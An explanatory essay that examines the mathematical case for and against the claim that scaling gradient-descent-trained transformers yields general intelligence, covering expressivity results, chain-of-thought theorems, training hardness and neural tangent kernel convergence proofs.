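# Can scaling backpropagation-trained networks by itself produce general intelligence? The mathematical argument and its gaps

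## The scaling claim and the parts a proof would need

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks of known design, trained by known methods, will reach general intelligence once they have enough parameters, data and computation. The networks most people have in mind are large language models, the programs behind current chatbots. Supporters usually argue from the fact that larger networks have kept doing things that smaller ones could not. Critics ask for a mathematical argument that such training produces circuits for logical and creative reasoning. A circuit is a group of connected units in a trained network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Judging such an argument requires some knowledge of how training works and a version of the claim exact enough to prove or refute.

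### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights start at random values, and training changes only the weights.

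Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

new w = old w − η × (derivative of the loss with respect to w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

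The smallest possible network has one parameter w and output w × x. If w is 0.5, the input x is 2 and the target is 3, the output is 1 and the squared-error loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new w is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3, which gives an output of 2.6 and a loss of 0.16. Another step gives w = 1.46 and a loss of 0.0064, and further steps approach w = 1.5, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, the same rule fails because each step moves w further from 1.5, first from 0.5 to 2.9 and then to −0.46.

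Backpropagation finds the derivative for a parameter deep inside a network by working backwards from the output. Adding a second parameter v = 2 makes the output v × w × x. The intermediate value w × x is 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 1. The derivative with respect to the output is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. Multiplying by v gives −4 for the intermediate value, and multiplying that by x gives −8 for w. Each result reuses the one computed before it, so a single backward pass yields the derivative for every parameter, even when there are billions. In practice, each update uses a small random batch of examples rather than the whole dataset, a variant called stochastic gradient descent.

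The update rule contains no term for reasoning. If a trained network reasons, it does so because reasoning lowered the loss and a path of small steps led to it. Most of the difficulty in proving claims about scaling comes from those two conditions.

Language models get their training examples from text. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) explains that no human has to label the text because the next item in a sequence can serve as the target. Given "the cat jumped on the", the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11 nats, for 0.5 it is 0.69, and for 0.01 it is 4.6. The average over a large body of text is the loss in nats per token. Developers call this stage pretraining.

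Current language models use a network design called the transformer, which applies a fixed number of layers to each token. Within each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes the result. The fixed number of layers limits how much step-by-step computation a transformer can do per token. Chain of thought loosens this limit by having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. The model can read these steps back, so each written token allows another pass through the layers. After pretraining, developers also apply reinforcement learning, which trains the model on rewards for its own attempts rather than on examples to imitate. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check of whether the answer to a mathematics or programming problem is right.

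### The hypothesis of 2020 and the demand for an argument

The scaling hypothesis in its current form owes most to Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about the language model GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced that May. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and much the same design. It could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had built it to. From this Branwen drew a "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. His "weak" version, which he attributed to DeepMind, holds that each component of a mind improves with size but that researchers must still find the components one at a time.

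The strong version rests on what Branwen called the pretraining thesis, which holds that human text depends on logic, causality and facts about the world, so a model that predicts text well enough has to capture them. He described how prediction loss falls, measured in bits per character, as a model learns. A random guesser needs 8 bits. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces reduces this to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2, the sentences begin to make sense. Humans manage something near 0.7. On this view, the remaining gap consists of the cases that take reasoning to predict.

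Branwen at first doubted the thesis. He accepted its logic but wrote that it felt "too much like a magic trick". A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but he questioned whether anyone could prove that a real model would reach that loss. The necessary text might not exist. The models might be too small by a hundred orders of magnitude, their design might not support abstraction at any size, or training might be used up on surface facts. GPT-3's performance changed his mind, not a proof.

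Tsvi later asked a sharper version of the same question in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate over how soon general intelligence will arrive. He tried to reconstruct the reasoning of people who expect it within a few years. On his account, they argue that AI systems now perform many new tasks and, though the systems may still do much worse on truly novel ones, current research programmes will soon succeed there too, by induction from past successes. Tsvi asked what justifies the induction, and complained that he rarely got an answer. He thinks a strong mind needs a large stock of algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very rich search, and that present performance is weak evidence that current designs contain them. The usual reply appears in *Will scaling work*, a dialogue in which a believer answers a sceptic by pointing to benchmark results that improved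 consistently over eight orders of magnitude. This only repeats the premise, because Tsvi had accepted the past record and asked why it should extend to a kind of task on which the record is poor.

"Scaling works" can mean two things. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also speak of a weak and a strong hypothesis, but they define them differently from Branwen. Their weak hypothesis is that loss falls along a predictable curve as computation grows, and their strong one is that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly separates the question of whether scaling will keep delivering gains from the question of whether those gains are enough for general intelligence. Someone can accept that loss will keep falling predictably and still deny that this leads to general intelligence.

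### Making the claim exact

The claim that scaling by itself produces general intelligence can mean at least three things. The parameters-only version is that enlarging the network is enough, even if the training data stay the same. This version is hard to defend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed larger models trained on too little data for their size.

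In the pretraining claim, parameters, data and computation grow together while the objective remains next-token prediction. Branwen's pretraining thesis argues for this claim. The broad claim covers any system trained by gradient descent, including systems that went through reinforcement learning and that use chain of thought and outside tools such as calculators or search engines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* states the optimistic position in roughly this broad form, with tool use, retrieval and chain of thought among its conditions.

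Practice has moved from the pretraining claim towards the broad one. Tsvi's opponent in the debate describes two changes: ChatGPT in November 2022, which added reinforcement learning from human ratings, and the reasoning models of September 2024, which added reinforcement learning on checkable answers. These changes give him confidence, since developers adopted new methods when the old ones were no longer enough. They also make a proof harder to assess, because what models have achieved since late 2024 supports the broad claim, but supports the pretraining claim only to the extent that pretraining produced those achievements. The broad claim is also easier to make true and less informative, since a network with access to a computer can run any program, and a success may owe as much to the program as to the network.

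"General intelligence" needs the same treatment. The best-known formal definition is that of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments and turn this into a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent under assessment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and simpler environments count for more. Suppose there were only two environments, one with K = 3 and one with K = 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complicated one gets 0.1125, so it ranks above an agent that scores 0.8 and 1.0, which gets about 0.101. The full sum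 softens this effect because it can include many more complicated environments than simple ones, but the weighting is still a choice, and not everyone accepts it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, that motivates the weights.

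A second drawback of the measure is that no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure as a whole is computable only asymptotically, so it does not directly provide a practical test. The formula also has no threshold, so anyone who wants to prove that a network reaches general intelligence in this sense has to pick a score. The natural choice is a human's score, but nobody knows what that is.

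Under a practical definition, a system has general intelligence if it performs at least as well as a typical professional on every task in some broad list of work that professionals do mainly by thinking. This is closer to what most people mean by the term. But how well a typical professional performs has to be measured and can't be derived mathematically, so any argument that ends in this definition needs at least one empirical premise. The tests add further doubt because, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out, researchers lack good theories of AI systems' cognitive abilities and so cannot be sure that a given test measures an ability rather than some by-product of the test.

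The scaling claim is also ambiguous about size, and this ambiguity causes the most trouble in informal arguments. A result may hold in the limit, meaning that some size is sufficient but it could be arbitrarily large, or it may hold at a size people could actually build. A lookup table shows why a result in the limit can have little practical value. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would list every possible passage of 20 tokens and the best prediction for the token that follows each. It would predict as well as anything can from 20 tokens, but it would need about 10^94 entries, while a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^80. Branwen made this point with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which solves the problem of intelligence in theory but would take impossible amounts of computation to run.

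Arguments that describe intelligence as search run into the same ambiguity. *From AGI to ASI* reasons that if search is central to intelligence, more computation means more search and so more intelligence. Branwen's later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), describes intelligence as a search over programs with enough computation. This is hard to dispute if computation is unlimited. But there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits and 10^301 of 1,000 bits, so trying them all is infeasible for any interesting problem, and the argument holds only if gradient descent searches far more efficiently. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman hypothesises that deep learning is a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. He presents this as unfinished and argues that someone should formalise it. Branwen lists puzzles that the search account leaves open,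 including why networks need so much more data than people do.

### Where a trained network's error comes from

A standard result in learning theory separates the sources of the gap between a trained network and the best possible predictor for a given kind of data. Even the best possible predictor has some loss, because no predictor can foresee every next word. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, compares it with three other predictors, each more realistic than the last. The loss figures below are invented for illustration.

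| Predictor | Loss on new text (nats per token) | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible predictor | 1.70 | |
| Best setting of this network's parameters | 1.80 | 0.10, approximation error |
| Setting with the lowest loss on the training data | 1.95 | 0.15, estimation error |
| Setting that training actually returns | 2.00 | 0.05, optimisation error |

The total excess, 0.30 nats, is the sum of the three:

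excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a network of a given size and design cannot compute every function. Estimation error arises because the training data are a finite sample, so the parameter setting that fits the sample best is not quite the one that fits the world best. Optimisation error arises because training stops early or gets stuck. For example, if both parameters v and w in the two-parameter network start at 0, both derivatives are 0, so gradient descent never changes them, although the loss is 9.

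A larger network lowers the approximation error and, in the classical analysis, raises the estimation error. More data lower the estimation error. Looser optimisation saves time that can be used to process more data, and Bottou and Bousquet show that this trade can be worthwhile. When computing time is the scarce resource, stochastic gradient descent is among the worst methods for minimising the training loss but among the best for performance on new data. This somewhat helps the case for scaling, since a network can learn well even when its training loss is only crudely minimised.

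The three-way split holds for any network by definition, but the guarantees in the same paper assume models whose outputs depend linearly on their parameters and whose loss has a single minimum. Deep networks satisfy neither condition. One of the simpler bounds on estimation error grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to examples, so a network a hundred times larger trained on the same data gets a bound ten times worse. Real networks often do better than such classical bounds suggest, and nobody can calculate their actual error from the formula.

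Nearly all of Branwen's 2020 doubts fit this scheme. The doubt that the world contains enough text concerns estimation error. The doubts that models are too small by a hundred orders of magnitude, or that their designs cannot support abstraction at all, concern approximation. The doubt that training will ever get beyond surface facts concerns optimisation.

Driving all three errors to zero would still not finish the argument. They measure average performance on text of the same kind as the training text, and general intelligence is a claim about reasoning, including reasoning about things the text does not contain. If one token in a thousand takes real reasoning to predict, and a model loses an extra nat on each of those, its average loss rises by only 0.001. A complete argument for the scaling hypothesis would have to establish the following:

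1. Some setting of the parameters, in a network of affordable size, carries out the reasoning procedures in question.
2. Gradient descent from a random start reaches such a setting, or one as good, in an affordable number of steps.
3. The procedure learned from a finite sample also gives correct results on new cases.
4. The loss falls fast enough with size, data and computation to reach the required level at a cost someone can pay.
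5. A loss at that level implies the ability to reason.
6. The ability extends to ideas that are absent from the training data.

The steps are not fully independent. A direct proof of steps 1 to 3 for a rich enough set of procedures would make step 5 unnecessary, because it would already establish the reasoning ability. Most informal arguments instead skip the procedures and go from a falling loss (step 4) to ability (step 5).

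### What would count as having shown it

Mathematical arguments vary in strictness, and the strictest is a theorem. A theorem here might state that, for text with certain properties, gradient descent on a transformer with at least N parameters and D tokens returns, with probability 0.99, a network that solves at least 95 per cent of the problems in a stated class. Nobody has a mathematical description of human text, so the theorem would have to assume one. How far its conclusion applied in practice would then depend on how well the assumption matches real text, which again has to be measured.

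A missing theorem is weak evidence against scaling, though, because methods in this field have repeatedly worked before anyone could prove that they would. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, recall that classical theory gave clean guarantees for simple learning systems, and that deep networks then trained and generalised better than those guarantees could explain.

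Simon and colleagues argue for a less strict standard, a theory like those of physics, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict measurable quantities from first principles using well-tested approximations, and it would describe typical behaviour, whereas classical theory bounds the worst case. They are optimistic because the network, the data, the loss and the update rule are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight and derivative during training. The difficulty is that billions of quantities interact nonlinearly and the data are hard to describe simply.

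They cite five bodies of work as evidence that the theory is on its way. Researchers have solved the training process exactly in simplified settings, such as networks without nonlinear steps, the smallest of which is the two-parameter network v × w × x. They have also found limits, such as infinitely wide networks, in which the mathematics becomes tractable. Simple empirical laws describe some overall quantities, including how the loss changes with scale. Theorists have learned to separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate from the rest of the training process. Finally, different networks show common behaviour, including similar internal representations, which suggests general causes.

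The paper also sets out seven requirements for the theory. It should be fundamental, with results that follow from the training process itself and don't permanently rely on convenient assumptions. It should be mathematical, making unambiguous quantitative statements, and predictive, so that simple, repeatable experiments can check them. It should be comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in a single picture that gives up detail for insight. It should be intuitive and useful. For Simon and colleagues, usefulness includes less trial and error in choosing training settings, better tools for designing datasets and firmer foundations for AI safety work. Lastly, it should be humble, meaning explicit about where it breaks down, which they expect to happen in many small or handcrafted cases.

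This is a research programme, and Simon and colleagues call current understanding primitive and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice. The seven requirements don't include predicting which reasoning abilities a network will acquire, so a theory could meet all seven and settle much of steps 2 to 4 without addressing step 5. Simon and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, to help with this. They compare it to biology and learning mechanics to physics.

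The loosest standard is extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past results and extending it. Extrapolation can be good evidence even without an explanation of why the curve holds, provided the curve could have failed. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find that the loss curve passes this test, since the loss might at any point stop falling as predicted. They think the claim about new abilities does not pass, because its defenders do not specify in advance which abilities will appear or when. Branwen conceded something close to this in 2020. He estimated that a further thousandfold increase in computation would cut GPT-3's loss by about another 30 per cent, but said he did not know what a model would gain from that and knew of nobody who did.

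## Showing that a network can carry out a reasoning procedure

The first step of the argument is about expressivity, the range of functions that a network of a given size and design can compute with some setting of its parameters, whether or not training would find that setting.

### Universal approximation and the curse of dimensionality

The best-known result is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, with Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved a more general one the same year. It applies to a network with a single layer of N units between input and output:

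g(x) = a₁ × σ(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + a_N × σ(w_N · x + b_N)

The input x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and σ is the nonlinear step. For every continuous function f and every error ε above zero, some N and some choice of weights put g(x) within ε of f(x) at every x. Cybenko's proof covered S-shaped steps, and later work extended the result to nearly any step that isn't a polynomial, including the one that replaces negative values with zero.

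The theorem's weakness is that it sets no limit on N. Suppose that moving every input by at most 0.1 never changes f by more than 0.1. We can then divide each input's range into five intervals of length 0.2 and record the value of f at the centre of each resulting box, and that value will be off by at most 0.1 anywhere in the box. One input requires 5 recorded values, two require 25, and 100 require 5^100, or about 10^70. This is the lookup table again, and the theorem allows it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, point out that universal approximation extends to transformers but does not show how large a transformer a specific task requires.

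Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in *Optimal Nonlinear Approximation* (1989) that cleverer schemes hit a similar wall if they have to handle every function of a given smoothness:

number of parameters ≥ c × ε^(−d/r)

The number r counts the successive derivatives of f that exist and stay below a fixed bound, so a larger r means a smoother function. For an error of 0.1 and d = 100, the power of ε is 10^100 when r = 1 and 10^10 when r = 10. The second figure is smaller than the number of parameters in GPT-3. The constant c depends on d and r and can be tiny, which is why the grid needs only 10^70. The growth rate is more informative than these totals. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 2^100 (about 10^30) when r = 1, and by 1,024 when r = 10. Mathematicians call this exponential growth with the number of inputs the curse of dimensionality.

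The bound assumes that a small change in f makes only a small change in the parameters. Dmitry Yarotsky showed in 2018 that, without this condition, very deep networks can halve the exponent for r = 1, which still leaves 10^50 parameters.

All of this concerns the worst function in a very large class. It doesn't show that networks are unable to reason, because reasoning procedures are not arbitrary smooth functions. Many have short programs, and a much better result exists for those.

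### Copying a program into a network

A Boolean circuit is a fixed wiring of gates, each of which computes AND, OR or NOT on bits. (This sense of "circuit" differs from the one used for parts of trained networks.) A network can copy each gate with one unit or less:

- AND: max(0, x + y − 1)
- OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)
- NOT: 1 − x

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) treats AND, OR and NOT gates as special cases of a threshold gate, which counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. A network unit works in much the same way.

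A table showing whether every possible string of 100 bits contains an odd number of ones would have 2^100 rows, about 10^30. But 99 exclusive-or gates can solve the problem, and a network can compute each gate with a single unit, as x + y − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1). The input has 100 dimensions, as in the bound above, but 99 units are enough because the function breaks into small reusable pieces.

In general, if the number of gates in a circuit grows as a polynomial in the input length n (such as n² or n³), a network of polynomial size can reproduce the circuit. Programs can also be converted into circuits. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, in which a head follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a classical conversion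 that turns T steps of a Turing machine into a circuit of about T × log T gates. A million steps become roughly 20 million gates, up to a constant factor, and current networks are large enough to hold a circuit of that size.

So if an efficient program for a procedure exists, a network of manageable size that runs it also exists. We know such programs for checking a proof or solving linear equations. Nobody has written one for forming a useful new concept, so the claim that a network of manageable size can do this assumes that an efficient program exists. Someone who believes that a computer could simulate a brain with a reasonable amount of computation will accept that assumption, but it hasn't been proved.

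### Why depth matters

The copied network needs as many layers as the circuit has gates on its longest path. Matus Telgarsky showed in 2015 how expensive it can be to use fewer. His example starts from a tent-shaped function that two units can compute:

t(x) = 2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − 1/2)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the tent function t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying t to its own output gives two teeth, because the first output covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further application doubles the number of teeth. Ten layers with 20 units in total produce a sawtooth of 512 teeth, made of 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with one layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so the same sawtooth takes at least 1,023 units. For the sawtooth produced by 50 layers, the deep network uses 100 units, while a one-layer network needs at least about 10^15.

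The gap remains when the shallow network only has to approximate the sawtooth. In 2016 Telgarsky extended the result to cases where the shallower network also has several layers. The result proves that some functions need depth, but a sawtooth is not a typical reasoning task. Researchers have found more natural examples for transformers.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer's fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) limits it by converting it into a circuit of threshold gates. They assume that every number inside the network has at most c × log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. A function of one such number has at most n^c possible inputs, so a circuit three levels deep can compute it with a lookup table. Only attention combines values from all n positions, and threshold gates can add n short numbers in a fixed number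 of levels. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of circuit levels. If the addition took five levels, a 100-layer transformer would become a circuit of 1,903 levels by their formula, for any input length.

TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. It includes integer multiplication, division and sorting, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

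A problem that probably lies outside it is finding the final order of five objects after n permutations. If they start as ABCDE, swapping the first two gives BACDE, moving the first to the end then gives ACDEB, and swapping the last two gives ACDBE. Applying the permutations one at a time takes n steps. Combining neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes about log₂ n rounds, which is 10 for a thousand permutations and 20 for a million. A transformer of fixed depth would have to do it in the same number of rounds however large n is.

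David Barrington proved in 1986 that this permutation-composition problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with polynomial size and depth that grows as log n. If a fixed-depth transformer could compose permutations at every length, TC0 would equal NC1. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion that no fixed-depth transformer can do this is conditional on TC0 ≠ NC1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists as open even whether TC0 equals P, the seemingly much larger class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

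Adding parameters does not lift the limit if the number of layers stays the same. Feng and colleagues proved this for evaluating arithmetic expressions, again assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1. For any fixed depth and any polynomial width, such as n^10, there is some input length n at which every transformer of that size gets some expressions wrong. Extra width lets a layer do more operations in parallel, but not operations that depend on each other's results. The theorem does not cover widths that grow faster than every polynomial, but a network that wide amounts to a lookup table.

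Larger models usually have more layers, and the bound describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. If one round of pairing took four layers, 80 layers would be enough for a million permutations. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise note that their result doesn't rule out a transformer solving hard problems exactly on short inputs. The bound is more worrying for problems with no known shortcut like pairing. One example is Horn-clause satisfiability, which tests whether a set of facts and if-then rules is consistent and is one of the most basic forms of logical deduction. If TC0 ≠ P, a single pass cannot solve it in general.

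Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that the limit is inherent to the scaling approach. Developers can train transformers at enormous scale because the computation runs in parallel, and any equally parallel design would probably have a similar limit. They add that the restriction might even help learning by narrowing the set of possible solutions, though they have no evidence for this.

### Writing the steps down

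The TC0 bound does not apply to models that read their own output, as they do in chain of thought. With the five objects, the model can write the current order after each permutation. To produce the next order, it needs only the last order it wrote and the next permutation in the input. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible permutations, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every case, and a fixed number of layers can hold that table. After n written steps, the model has composed n permutations.

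Li and colleagues tested this on small transformers, training a new one for each sequence length. The models solved the task with chain of thought, but without it their accuracy mostly stayed near 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among five answers. To check whether the benefit came only from the extra information in the worked steps, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These models did much worse.

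Their theorem generalises the trick to any Boolean circuit. The model writes the value of one gate per token. Its position encoding, the part of the input that identifies a token's place in the sequence, stores the type of the next gate and the places of its two inputs. Attention fetches those two values, and the small network in the layer computes the gate. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, the first gate is NOT of the first input, and the second gate is AND of the second input and the first gate's output. The model writes 1 for the first gate and 1 for the second. A circuit of T gates takes T tokens, however deep it is, because the model reads the earlier values it has written instead of recomputing them. This explains why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only a row of dots did no better than one that answered at once, since the dots carry no intermediate results.

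The construction needs a different set of position encodings for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, avoid this with a single transformer that imitates a Turing machine at every length. Each token it writes records one step of the machine: the new internal state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. The next step then goes as follows:

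1. Attention adds up the recorded moves to find where the head is. Right, right, left puts it one place to the right of the start.
2. Attention finds the most recent step at which the head was in that place.
3. The model reads off the symbol written there, or takes it from the original input.
4. The small network applies the machine's rule table, and the model writes the result as the next token.

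One token therefore simulates one machine step. An ordinary computer can also simulate the transformer with a moderate amount of computation, since each new token attends only to the tokens before it. With 1,000 input tokens and 9,000 written ones, that is at most 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 look-ups per attention operation. Together, the two simulations show that a transformer allowed a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

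| Written steps for an input of n tokens | At n = 1,000 | What the model can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | Little more, and no known reasoning problem benefits |
| About n | 1,000 | Anything a Turing machine does in about n steps, including composing permutations |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
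| Any polynomial in n | | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because few chains are possible. Ten written bits, for example, allow only 1,024 chains, and a shallow circuit can check all of them at once.

Small models can do this. Feng and colleagues construct a five-layer transformer that evaluates arithmetic expressions of any length by writing out the steps in ordinary mathematical notation, and a four-layer transformer that solves systems of linear equations. For simplicity, both work with whole numbers modulo a prime.

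### Precision, memory and recent refinements

These theorems depend on how many bits the network uses for each number. Li and colleagues show that transformers with a fixed number of bits and no chain of thought can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class than TC0. AC0 circuits cannot decide whether a long string has an odd number of ones. With chain of thought, a fixed number of bits is enough for their circuit construction, provided the length of each token's vector grows as log n. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow as log(n + t), where t is the number of written steps. Real models use 32 bits or fewer. Older proofs that transformers can run any program often assumed unlimited precision, which no hardware has.

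Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation also idealises attention by averaging evenly over the best-matching tokens, whereas real models use softmax, which gives every token some weight. It rescales values between layers in a slightly non-standard way, too. A 2026 result cited by Kolaitis and Sengupta removes the idealisation of attention by showing that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought has no length limit.

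The memory requirement is harder to dismiss. The model must be able to read the whole chain, but real models have a fixed context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. For an input of n tokens, a chain of n² steps fits in that window only if n is at most about 500. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. A model with a fixed window and nowhere else to store results has finitely many possible states, so strictly speaking it is not a Turing machine. The same is true of a laptop, and in both cases the practical question is whether the memory is large enough for the task.

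Chain length also matters at a finer scale than the table shows. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that slightly longer chains solve strictly more problems. For example, n^1.01 steps are enough for some problems that no chain proportional to n can solve. Earlier simulations could only establish such a gap between a step budget and its ninth power. The new theorem does not depend on an unproven conjecture such as TC0 ≠ NC1, and it implies that no single polynomial budget is enough for every problem in P.

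A network can also carry out the extra steps internally. Looped transformers send their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) summarises results showing that looping can match any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of rounds, and can do more when the number of rounds is logarithmic in the input length. Looping has this advantage because each loop updates every position. For example, 20 rounds of composing permutations in pairs could combine a million of them, which 20 written tokens could not do.

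Suitable parameters therefore exist for procedures with efficient programs, even in a shallow transformer if it uses chain of thought. But people chose the weights in all these constructions by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal note that no training method can teach a network to compute something that no setting of its weights can compute, but that training may never reach a setting that works even when one exists.

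## Showing that gradient descent finds the procedure

Step 2 of the argument requires gradient descent to get from random weights to suitable ones in an affordable number of steps.

### Hardness in the worst case

The oldest results are discouraging. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights let a three-unit network classify a given list of labelled examples correctly. The network has two hidden units and one output unit, and each outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most theorists believe that none exists.

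Simplifying the network or the data doesn't make training much easier. Froese and Hertrich (2023) prove in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that training a two-layer network remains NP-hard even when each input is only two numbers. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) cites a proof that training a single unit is already NP-hard if the unit replaces negative values with zero. It also proves that training slightly larger networks is among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class contains NP and is probably larger.

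These are all worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some datasets, but it may still work on typical ones. The results also concern finding the best possible fit with a network of fixed size, and a larger network can make the problem easy. Suppose a network with 1,000 hidden units and random hidden weights must fit 1,000 examples. Choosing only the output weights means solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which nearly always have a solution.

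### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

The best-known positive theorems extend this idea to networks in which gradient descent trains every layer. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, analysed how one small training step changes a network's outputs. If the loss is half the squared error, the change is approximately

change in output on x = −η × [K(x, x₁) × error₁ + … + K(x, xₙ) × errorₙ]

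Here η is the learning rate and x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a step that corrects the output on one input also changes the output on another. K(x, x′) is the derivative of the output on x with respect to a parameter, times the same derivative on x′, summed over all parameters.

In most networks K changes as the weights change. As *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) explains, Jacot and colleagues proved that K approaches a fixed kernel as the layers become infinitely wide. With so many weights, each one has to move only slightly to change the output as required, so the derivatives stay close to their initial values.

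Once K is fixed, the training process is easy to solve. Suppose there are two training examples, K is 1 for each example with itself and 0.5 between them, and the learning rate is 0.5. If both errors are 1, each falls by 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75, to 0.25. If the errors are 1 and −1, each shrinks by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, to 0.75 and −0.75. Each further step multiplies the errors by 0.25 in the first case and by 0.75 in the second. Any pair of errors is a sum of multiples of these two pairs, so both errors go to zero whatever the labels are.

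Other researchers proved similar results for finite networks. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018) covered networks with one hidden layer. The proof required a width that grew as the sixth power of the number of examples, which is 10^18 units for 1,000 examples before other factors. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended the approach to deeper networks. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proved that stochastic gradient descent reaches 100 per cent training accuracy in polynomial time if no two inputs are nearly the same and the width is a large enough polynomial in the number of layers and examples.

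Later work reduced the required size. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reduced the width to the square of the number of examples, multiplied by the depth. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) had already shown that a number of parameters proportional to the number of examples is enough. Even this does not describe large language models well. Chinchilla trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and no model can predict every token of its training text with certainty, so zero training error is not a realistic goal for these models.

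The theorems also prove too little for step 2. They guarantee that a network fits its training labels, even when those labels are random. Kawaguchi and Huang found that networks covered by their guarantee generalised well on a natural dataset but not on a random one, so something other than the guarantee must explain the difference.

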